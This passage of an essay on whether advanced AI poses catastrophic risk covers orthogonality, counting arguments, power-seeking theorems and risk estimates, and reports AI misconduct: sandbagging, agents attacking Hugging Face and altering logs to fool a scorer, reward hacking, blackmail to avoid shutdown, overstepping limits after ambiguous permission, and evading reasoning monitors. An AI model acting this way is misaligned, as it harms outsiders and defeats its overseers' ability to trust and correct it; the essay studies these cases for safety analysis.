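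Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary, much improved AlphaGo. For the argument to work, the program must be able to work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it must be unable to work out that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that stabbing people is best avoided because it hurts them. They see no principled way to separate the reasoning it can do from the reasoning it cannot.

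### Reflecting on a goal without changing it

The best reply is that the machine could have all of these thoughts and still act as it did before. The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent machine can have, and it doesn't limit what the machine can believe about ethics.

Several readers made this point when Müller and Cannon posted their paper online for criticism. One of them imagined that all of humanity is locked in secret prisons, except for one person inside a simulation full of characters who look human but feel nothing. A game of Go is under way in the simulation, and everyone will go free if white wins or be tortured forever if black wins. The person would bribe black's player, take care to stay alive and stop anyone who might help black. She would fully understand the suggestion that an honourable defeat is better than a victory by bribery, but it would not change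 her mind. A machine whose only goal was to win at Go could treat real people as she treats the characters, even with no prisoners to free.

An agent also has a reason to resist changes to its goals, because it has to judge a proposed change by the goals it has now. A machine that values paperclips will expect fewer paperclips if it stops valuing them. Bostrom allows exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it.

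*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that drops a goal does not neglect any goal it still has. This may show that dropping a goal is not irrational. But an agent considering the change beforehand still has the old goal, and can see that dropping it would make it less likely to be achieved.

Müller and Cannon anticipate a version of the main reply. They accept that a machine might know its goal was wrong and not be motivated to act on that knowledge, but they say that anyone who relies on this possibility has to defend it. They also consider a defence based on relativism, which holds that reflecting on goals is pointless because no goal is better than any other. They point out that people who warn about extinction could then call it bad only by their own ethics. But the main reply does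 not depend on relativism, because even if some goals are better than others, a machine could know which ones are better without being motivated to pursue them.

Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower orthogonality thesis, partly with the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent far too demanding for any real computer. AIXI looks for the actions that will earn it the most of whatever reward someone has specified. Müller and Cannon object that AIXI cannot revise its reward and so does not reflect on goals at all. That is true, but AIXI could still plan in an enormous range of environments, including ones that contain people who reflect on ethics. This shows that very broad competence without any revision of goals is at least coherent.

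To prove the argument unsound, Müller and Cannon would need to show that reflection would change a machine's goals for the better, and they have not. But their objection does give a reason to think a machine's goals are harder to predict. People sometimes revise deep commitments, often by weighing the things they care about against each other, and a system that learned from human writing may have a similar mixture of aims. Reflection could lead such a system to give up either a harmful goal or a harmless one.

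### Counting the possible goals

People usually support the claim that most goals are harmful with the counting argument, which holds that nearly all possible goals leave no place for human beings, so a trained system will probably have one of those. In a report on AI scheming, Carlsmith discusses a version about schemers, which are systems that behave well in training only because this helps them pursue some other goal later. A schemer could have almost any ultimate goal, whereas a system that values good behavior for its own sake needs a fairly specific one. Because more goals are compatible with scheming, one might expect training to produce a schemer.

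Belrose and Pope (2024) object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn to add. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a network on 992 sums with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such sums, and about 10^430,096,561 ways to answer the full set while getting those 992 right. Practically all of these give wrong answers to most of the other sums. If training had picked one at random, the network would have failed on any sum it had not seen, but it learned to add.

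Networks that fail in this way exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded some networks for doing badly on new examples, and these networks were almost perfect on the training examples but no better than a coin toss on others. Ordinary training found a network that got 98.5% of the new examples right, even though bad networks were close by. Training therefore does not pick at random from all the networks that fit the data.

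Defenders of counting answered that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Hubinger pointed out that simple rules correspond to more settings of a network's internal numbers than complicated rules do, so someone who counts settings will expect networks to learn a simple rule like addition. Counting then remains a workable method, but the result now depends on which goals are simple for a network to represent, and nobody can tell that from a list of possible goals.

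A better reply in the same discussion is that almost any goal is compatible with good behaviour in training. A system that understood its situation and wanted something else could still give the right answers until it no longer needed to. A faulty method of addition shows up as soon as someone tries a new sum, but a faulty goal might stay hidden until the system had power. The findings about addition are therefore good evidence against naive counting but much weaker evidence for Belrose and Pope's conclusion that people should give scheming a probability of about 0.1% or less.

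Training can produce the wrong goal. Another participant in the discussion recalled an experiment by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, who trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The program learned to go right, whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers moved the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels, the program learned to collect it. It did not learn any of the astronomically many strange goals that would also have fitted the new levels.

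*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand to show that there is no neutral way to count. In the puzzle, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and a straight line is drawn at random from one point on the edge to another. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on the procedure for drawing it, which the word "random" doesn't specify. If the two ends are random points on the edge, the probability is 1/3. If the line is drawn through a random point on a radius, at a right angle to that radius, it is 1/2. If the midpoint of the line is a random point inside the circle, it is 1/4.

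A commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any procedure, unless someone put a lot of specific information into it. The post's author answered that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, yet it was not hard for a selection process to favour legs.

The commenter is right that friendly goals are unlikely to arise by luck. But developers give systems a great deal of specific information about what people value, by training them on human writing and rewarding answers that people approve of. Counting the possible goals shows that training has to achieve something difficult, but not whether it succeeds.

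### Theorems about power

The claim that most goals favour harmful means has more formal support. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems about agents that keep their options open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) explains and criticises them. The agent in the theorems moves between a finite number of states, each with a reward. Its power in a state is roughly how well it can expect to do from there, averaged over the ways rewards might be assigned to the states.

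Turner and colleagues then shuffle the rewards so that different states become valuable. They prove that if one action allows a copy of every future that another allows, and perhaps more, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first action as favour the second. Shutdown usually leads to a single state that the agent can never leave, so most goals, in this sense, favour avoiding it.

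In a small example, an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on and choose one of three outcomes. Shutdown and each outcome are given independent random values between 0 and 1. Shutdown is the best of the four a quarter of the time, so the agent stays on with a probability of 75%. With 99 outcomes instead of three, the probability would be 99%. Small changes to the example give very different results.

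| Change to the example | Chance that the agent stays on |
|---|---|
| No change | 75% |
| Chance, rather than the agent, picks A, B or C | 50% |
| Staying on works only half the time, and failure has a value of 0 | 37.5% |
| Nine harmless outcomes, from which the agent can choose, replace shutdown | 25% |
| Training makes shutdown the most valuable outcome nine times out of ten | 10% |

The 50% figure illustrates a theorem in Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*. If an agent's desires are random in the way he specifies, then in any one-off choice between two acts it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would bring it vast resources. The agent favours staying on only when it can choose again later, because it then compares shutdown with the best of A, B and C.

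Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving one's present desires in many decisions and, under a stronger assumption, a bias towards acts with more predictable results. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. A preference for keeping choices open can lead an agent to risk its survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent with random desires will usually prefer to play, because playing leaves more choices open.

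The chance that an attempt to take power will fail also matters. In the example, most random goals favour shutdown if staying on works half the time, but most again favour staying on if it works more than two-thirds of the time. This makes the argument stronger for very capable machines, which would presumably fail less often. Gallow warns, however, that assuming power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence already assumes something about what it wants, since a drawback is something an agent does not want.

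The nine harmless outcomes are a small version of what Thorstad calls Dreamland. He imagines replacing shutdown with a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it, which would give developers an easy way to make a dangerous machine safe. But a clever machine would more likely value all these states about equally, in which case their number is not a good guide to its behaviour. The theorems' conclusion about shutdown is open to the same doubt.

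Thorstad's other main concern is training. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling these values would make him a criminal, but it is not just luck that he isn't one, because he did not get his values by shuffling. An AI system is trained, so it doesn't get its values that way either. It might still learn bad values, but we can't tell how likely this is by counting the ways its values could be shuffled.

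Even an agent that stays on won't necessarily harm anyone. If only outcome A harms people, the agent in the unchanged example chooses it 25% of the time. The chance of harm rises to 75% only if B and C also require taking power from people. Thorstad thinks writers on the subject move too quickly from the claim that power would help with many goals to the claim that agents would pursue it, and then to the claim that they would pursue it until humanity had permanently lost control. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which can seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

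One answer to some of these objections is that most real goals take a long time to achieve, so an agent would do well to gather resources first and decide how to use them later. When a critic raised a case like this, Gallow replied that such plans are more likely to be chosen because there are more of them, but less likely because their results are less predictable. He did not know which would matter more. He also said that anyone who objects to his results should object to how he spreads probability over desires. That objection is fair, since real AI systems do not get their desires from his distribution or from Turner's.

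In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli addressed another worry, that real systems are not perfect optimisers. They extended the results to any agent whose choices can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing its settings. The theorems now apply more widely, but they are still based on counting settings and do not show which ones training will produce.

In the bank example, Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Bostrom's pi machine values none of these, so it would have no such reason to hold back. To be as restrained as Thorstad, a machine would have to acquire values like his and give them enough weight. Thorstad expects capable systems to learn such values, and reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused when he suggested infecting people with tumours to speed up cancer research. A refusal in a conversation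 shows that the model understood the moral objection, but it is weaker evidence that a much more powerful system would act on that objection.

### The weakest premise that would be enough

Thorstad asks defenders to show that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Step 4 can be true even if most agents would not do this, because one powerful enough machine could cause a catastrophe. The proportion of all possible minds that are dangerous also does not matter, since people will build only a tiny and unrepresentative selection of possible minds. Step 4 does not require Bostrom's stronger suggestion that catastrophe is the default outcome.

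To be complete, the argument needs at least the premise that there is a non-negligible probability that at least one machine capable of taking control from people will have aims that lead it to harm or disempower them permanently. If step 3 has a realistic chance of being true, this premise makes catastrophic harm a realistic prospect. How high the probability must be to justify caution depends on what would be lost by being cautious, which is a matter for step 5.

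Because this premise does not use the word "intelligence", Müller and Cannon cannot object that the word changes its meaning. They could still argue that reflection makes harmful aims unlikely, but that is a claim about probability and needs evidence. The orthogonality thesis removes one reason for thinking the probability is zero, namely that a sufficiently intelligent machine could not have harmful aims. To show that the probability is high enough to matter, defenders of the argument need evidence about the aims that training produces.

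## What does the behaviour of today's AI systems add to the argument?

Researchers have begun to collect evidence about the aims training produces, mostly by giving AI systems chances to misbehave and counting how often they do. An older objection is that such evidence can never be reassuring, because a dangerous machine would behave well on purpose.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that a sufficiently intelligent machine with harmful goals would pass safety tests. If developers kept it in a closed, simulated environment and released it only after it had behaved well many times, it would realise that good behaviour would get it released. It would then cooperate until it was too strong for anyone to stop, and only afterwards pursue its harmful goals. Bostrom calls this change of behaviour the treacherous turn. A machine might also deliberately fail hard tests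 to hide how capable it had become.

In 2015 the legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compared Bostrom's answer with an argument in the philosophy of religion. Some atheists argue that a good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. Some suffering, such as that of a deer caught in a forest fire with nobody there to see it, does not seem to be required, so they conclude that God probably does not exist. Sceptical theists reply that God may have reasons beyond human understanding, so people cannot infer that suffering is pointless just because it seems pointless. Bostrom similarly denies that people can infer that a machine is safe just because it seems safe.

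Critics of sceptical theism say that this kind of doubt extends to everyday moral decisions. Someone who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding should obviously help, but a sceptical theist cannot rule out that the child's suffering serves a greater good, and so seems to have no firm reason to step in. Danaher argues that doubt about one machine also extends to others, but no further than machines. If an AI system could hide its intelligence, then a self-driving car or Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer, might already have been doing so in 2015.

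This leads to a dilemma. If the suspicion about Watson is absurd, Bostrom should drop or revise the treacherous turn, just as people rightly ignore David Hume's point that past sunrises do not prove the sun will rise tomorrow. Otherwise, researchers should shut down all AI development and hope that no existing system has crossed the threshold. Danaher does not choose between these conclusions, but he says that legitimate concerns about AI could survive his criticism and asks how far-fetched a possibility must be before the debate should stop giving it weight.

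### Evidence that could answer Danaher

The dilemma is less severe if evidence comes in degrees. A passed test is more reassuring the less often a dangerous machine would pass it. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of machines of some type have harmful aims and that safe machines always pass. If the dangerous ones pass 90% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of danger only from 10% to about 9%. If they pass 20% of the time, a pass lowers it to about 2%. A perfect deceiver would always pass, so a pass would be no evidence against one, but nobody had any reason to think Watson was one. To deceive its testers, a machine has to recognise a test, work out what the testers want and stick to a plan, and researchers can check whether it has these abilities.

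The history of weaker systems is also evidence. Bostrom accepts that there may be a brief period after a machine first thinks of deception and before it can hide that thought. If current training methods tend to produce hidden aims, some systems should have such aims before they can hide them well. A long series of increasingly capable models with no clumsy attempts at deception would have been evidence against Bostrom's argument.

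Researchers have found clumsy attempts at deception by today's AI systems. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a very small-scale case of a model playing dumb, from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), based on work with Apollo Research, also reports behaviour consistent with scheming in controlled tests of leading models.

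Other kinds of evidence depend less on what a machine reveals. Researchers can inspect a network's internal activity, or change its beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes. After an incident, they can rerun the same model in similar situations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants experiments that remove parts of the training data to find which parts caused the behaviour.

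### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. By mistake, perhaps 30 to 40% of the programs could not be broken into that way.

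Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own network until 19 July.

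The agents were trying to pass their test. They had already worked out how to produce the data they were supposed to retrieve, but they expected the automatic scorer to disqualify anyone who had obtained it the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not set up the check they expected, so they could have cheated without the attack.

The agents' written reasoning, which METR could read, shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. About 7% altered parts of the record of their own actions, apparently as small trials. Whenever they explained why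 they wanted to do this, their aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the copy of the report posted for discussion, includes one agent that called the activity malicious and decided not to take part.

These findings have limits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, and the investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. They found it unreliable and could not rule out that it had misled them.

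### Misaligned conduct or careless engineering

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, went further, calling the attack a major warning shot.

In July, Anthropic disclosed a similar incident in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during the company's own security tests, because someone had left a test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic at first gave a more reassuring explanation, telling Congress in a letter that the incident was best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the company later backed away from that letter.

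Poor engineering did contribute to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, failed to isolate them and took more than a week to notice what they had done. An OpenAI researcher also told METR that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations, which may explain why they followed one another's requests. But these mistakes better explain how the agents were able to attack Hugging Face than why they went ahead when they knew it was wrong.

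Testing different models in the same environment can help separate the two explanations. The UK AI Security Institute did this with a simulated internet, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on outside software in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. Since the environment was the same, the difference must come from the models, although the older ones may have completed fewer attacks partly because they were less skilled. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. It still occasionally attacked after the institute made the limits explicit in the instructions.

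The agents had a trivial goal and used harmful means because those means seemed useful, which is roughly what one would expect from Bostrom's instrumental convergence. Nothing in the incident suggests that they were hostile to people or wanted power for its own sake. The harm was also limited, and Hugging Face was able to cut the agents off. The incident therefore supports step 4 mainly by showing that AI agents will knowingly harm outsiders to complete an ordinary task.

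### How often models cheat

Judging how common misconduct is requires more than a single incident. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published how often AI agents cheated in 25 scenarios, where cheating meant exploiting a loophole to score well without really doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. The rate was 4.1% for both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

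The lowest rates are good news because they show that misconduct need not grow with ability. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, and it cheated least in Gray Swan's scenarios. In earlier tests, however, more capable models generally cheated more, according to NIST, the US standards agency. Those tests were impossible versions of common ones, created by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic. Training seems to matter a great deal. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) compared 13 models on a different set of tasks and found rates from 0% to 13.9%, which varied sharply with the style of training.

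An agent with a low rate of cheating can still cheat often if it has many opportunities. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says that agents meet such opportunities many times a day and that the rate should be very close to zero. If the opportunities are independent, an agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in a hundred opportunities, and one that cheats 4.1% of the time has a chance of over 98%. But most cheating of this kind does little harm, so these figures should not be treated as probabilities of catastrophe.

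### Models that learn to please their grader

Cheating rates do not show why a model behaves well. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's work, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it thinks the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both kinds of model behave the same way.

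Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to test whether a model favours its grader's preferences or its users'. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned from these that the grader rewarded a certain programming style and that users preferred the opposite style. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then measured how often each copy used the first style and subtracted the second copy's rate from the first's. A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preference, and a negative one means that it follows the users'. To check the method, they applied it to models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, and on short programming tasks it identified the right party each time.

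Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more, while their preferences among other parties changed little. In another experiment, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which later turned out to be necessary for finishing its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
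|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the later version believed that honesty earned a high score, it was more honest than the earlier one. An ordinary honesty test would therefore have shown an improvement if the model had recognised it as a test of honesty. Correcting such a model may also be difficult, since punishing dishonesty might only teach it to recognise when honesty is rewarded.

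The experiment does not show that OpenAI's released models behave this way, because the company normally adds safety training. Højmark and colleagues also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, which mostly involved programming. A model that pursues a high score does not necessarily pursue power. The researchers are concerned about what such a model would do if nobody was grading it, or if it could take control of the grading.

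### Alignment training that carried over

The best evidence on the other side comes from Anthropic. In 2025 its researchers found that models from several companies sometimes used blackmail in fictional scenarios, for example to stop engineers from shutting them down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to correct this in older Claude models. They measured misconduct in scenarios that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

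| Extra training | Amount of text, in tokens (word fragments) | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios much like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the model explaining its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice was the least like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. Yet training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much text from near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also did best on a separate audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, as misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

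In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about that statement and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. This reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of such training persisted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models can learn different values from identical alignment training if they were first trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. Developers can therefore influence what a model learns, even for situations quite unlike those it trained on. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that training gives a model more or less random aims.

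Developers can also mislead themselves about whether training has made a model safer. Training on near-copies of a safety test improved scores on that test but did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. Anthropic had used such material to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Fixing the blackmail problem also did not stop other kinds of misconduct. In later simulations of workplace tasks, Anthropic found agents that altered records, hid a change to a program or mislabelled a transcript.

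In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies models' inner workings. Lindsey reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carries over and some does not, but it suggests that their best results are not typical. The report deserves weight because an AI company has little to gain from saying this.

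### From present systems to superintelligence

All of these measurements are harder to interpret when a model knows it is being tested. According to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra also cheated least in Gray Swan's scenarios. It may have learned to be more honest, or it may have become better at noticing when someone is checking, and it is impossible to tell which from its score alone. Tests can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it would never do to actual people. The UK AI Security Institute considered test awareness the main limitation of its results.

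Researchers can also learn less than before from a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People may soon be unable to catch a deceptive model by reading its plans. Lindsey's team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity directly.

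The behaviour of today's AI systems is evidence about a future superintelligence, provided developers build it by similar methods. Training can produce aims nobody intended, in systems that understand the rules well enough to know they are breaking them, so it is hard to argue that the probability of harmful aims is negligible. Developers can also reduce misconduct substantially, which makes it just as hard to argue that harmful aims are inevitable.

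The rates of misconduct in today's systems cannot be applied to a superintelligence, which would have options that no present system has, including taking control permanently. Nobody can safely test what it would do with a real chance to take control. People can also still check much of what today's models do, which is how they discovered the misconduct. Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), could therefore consistently say in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models were pretty well aligned and that he remained very worried about future ones. Present misconduct is an equally poor basis for predicting doom. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so partly because they misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, and a more capable system might not make that mistake.

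A reasonable reply to Danaher's question about far-fetched possibilities is to give a scenario more weight as its parts appear in real systems. Several parts of the treacherous turn have appeared. Models have hidden their abilities, tampered with records and behaved better when they believed good behaviour would earn a high score. But they did these things to pass tests and finish tasks, and investigators have not traced any of this behaviour to a long-term plan to take power from people.

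## How likely is a catastrophe, and how are the estimates made?

Step 4 requires a non-negligible chance that some machine able to take control would use that control to harm people permanently. People who try to quantify that chance usually break it into parts, estimate each part and multiply. Some list everything that has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, while others list everything that could prevent one and estimate the chance that all of it fails.

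### Carlsmith's six claims

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out six claims that, if all true, would mean an existential catastrophe by 2070. They concern AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each claim, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

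| Claim about the years to 2070 | Probability, given the claims above it | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People will be able to build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems will seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
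| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was least confident of the third and fifth claims. He expected it to be very hard to give a system exactly the right aims, but thought developers might not need to, because they can also limit what it can do, monitor it and test it before release. The fifth claim is uncertain because a trillion dollars in damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far from losing control of the world, and people might act after a disaster of that size.

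In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Raising each of the first five probabilities by only ten percentage points is enough to bring the product to 12%. When he tried low and high values for the claims, his results ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

The first two claims look much more likely now than in 2021. AI systems already outperform the best people in parts of mathematics and programming, and companies compete to sell agents that carry out long plans. Setting both claims to 100% and leaving the others unchanged gives a product of 10%, but the others should probably change too. Carlsmith was relatively hopeful about the third partly because developers would have fifty years to work on it. Powerful systems have arrived much sooner, which is a reason to raise its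 probability, although Anthropic's success in training older Claude models to behave well in unfamiliar situations is a reason to lower it.

Carlsmith also warns of biases in the method. Each probability assumes that the earlier claims have come true, which is hard to imagine fully. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, people would presumably have been handling them badly, which would make the next claim more likely than it looks now. The number of claims also affects the result. Someone who never goes above 90% for any claim will get at most 53% from six claims and 28% from twelve, whatever the subject. Carlsmith again got about 5% with three claims, but he did not consider this much of a check because he was already used to thinking in terms of six.

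His product also leaves out other kinds of AI catastrophe, such as one in which people use obedient AI systems to seize power.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could avoid being destroyed by AI over the next few thousand years, and find four main ways. They define destruction as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives.

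In one scenario, which they call a technical plateau, the science proves too hard and nobody ever builds a sufficiently powerful system. They object that recent progress has been rapid and that a catastrophe may not require superintelligence. Millions of human-level systems in charge of the economy and of weapons might be dangerous enough.

Humanity could also ban the research, but many people do not accept that AI is so dangerous, and companies and governments have much to gain from it. Even those who fear it have little reason to stop while their rivals continue. A bad accident might change this, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars remain legal even though they kill more than a million people a year. Cappelen and his co-authors think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, was clearly caused by an AI system, and has no simple fix. The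 attack on Hugging Face did limited damage, and much of it resulted from careless engineering that OpenAI could correct. Two members of Congress have since announced a bill to ban superintelligence, according to CBS News, but no ban has become law.

If powerful AI systems do appear, humanity might survive through alignment, meaning that the systems' goals don't lead them to destroy people. Indifference to humanity would be enough. This is difficult to achieve because companies want AI workers that will advance their interests against competitors, most goals use up scarce resources, and machines may resist human control. Even if a machine flew off into space and left everyone alone, the risk would remain, because developers would go back to work on one they could use.

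The last way is oversight, in which people reliably detect dangerous systems and disable them. Every method relies on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks add up over time. A safeguard with a 0.1% chance of failing each year has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand years. Also, when systems are safe, developers tend to respond by building more powerful ones.

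The long time frame makes bans and oversight look worse than they would to someone concerned with the next few decades. An annual risk of 0.1% adds up to only about 1% over ten years.

### Multiplying the failures

AI destroys humanity only if all four protections fail. Cappelen and his co-authors calculate the probability of this from the estimates of several imaginary people. Each estimate below is the probability that a protection succeeds if those to its left have failed.

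| Person | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in bans | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident as the pessimist in each protection, so their estimated chance of destruction is 6,561 times smaller. Cappelen and his co-authors consider the strong optimist's figures unreasonable and think the risk is at least 5%. They point out that someone who gives plateaus and bans together an 80% chance of success must still be at least 75% confident in alignment or oversight to get below 5%. Optimists have to defend that confidence, but the argument does not refute them, because an engineer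 who regards alignment as an ordinary technical problem might be more than 75% confident without feeling reckless.

Such a table is easy to fill in wrongly, by estimating how likely each protection is to fail without assuming that the others have failed. This matters if one cause can defeat several protections. A deceptive system, for instance, might fool its testers, its overseers and the politicians who would otherwise have banned it. Suppose there is a 5% chance of something that defeats all four protections at once, while each one's overall failure rate stays the same.

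| Overall failure rate of each protection | All four fail, if independent | All four fail, with a 5% chance of a common cause | All four fail, if they always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.25% | 9.8% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 5% | 10% |

The common cause raises the risk modestly when the protections are unreliable, but multiplies it by 500 when they are good. Anyone who claims that the risk is tiny because there are many safeguards therefore needs to show that the safeguards would not all fail for the same reason.

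### Who has to prove their case?

Critics often dismiss accounts of AI catastrophe as speculative. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that accounts of survival are speculative too, and that asking for them puts the burden of proof on those who think the risk is small.

The arithmetic doesn't favour either side. When Carlsmith restated his six claims as six ways in which things could turn out well, his estimate of the risk was still about 5%. But the choice of list can greatly change the estimates of people who are unsure. Someone who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question gets a 1.6% chance of disaster from Carlsmith's six claims, 6.25% from the four protections, and 94% from a list of four separate dangers, any one of which would be fatal. A person who hasn't thought about the individual questions learns nothing about AI from any of these figures.

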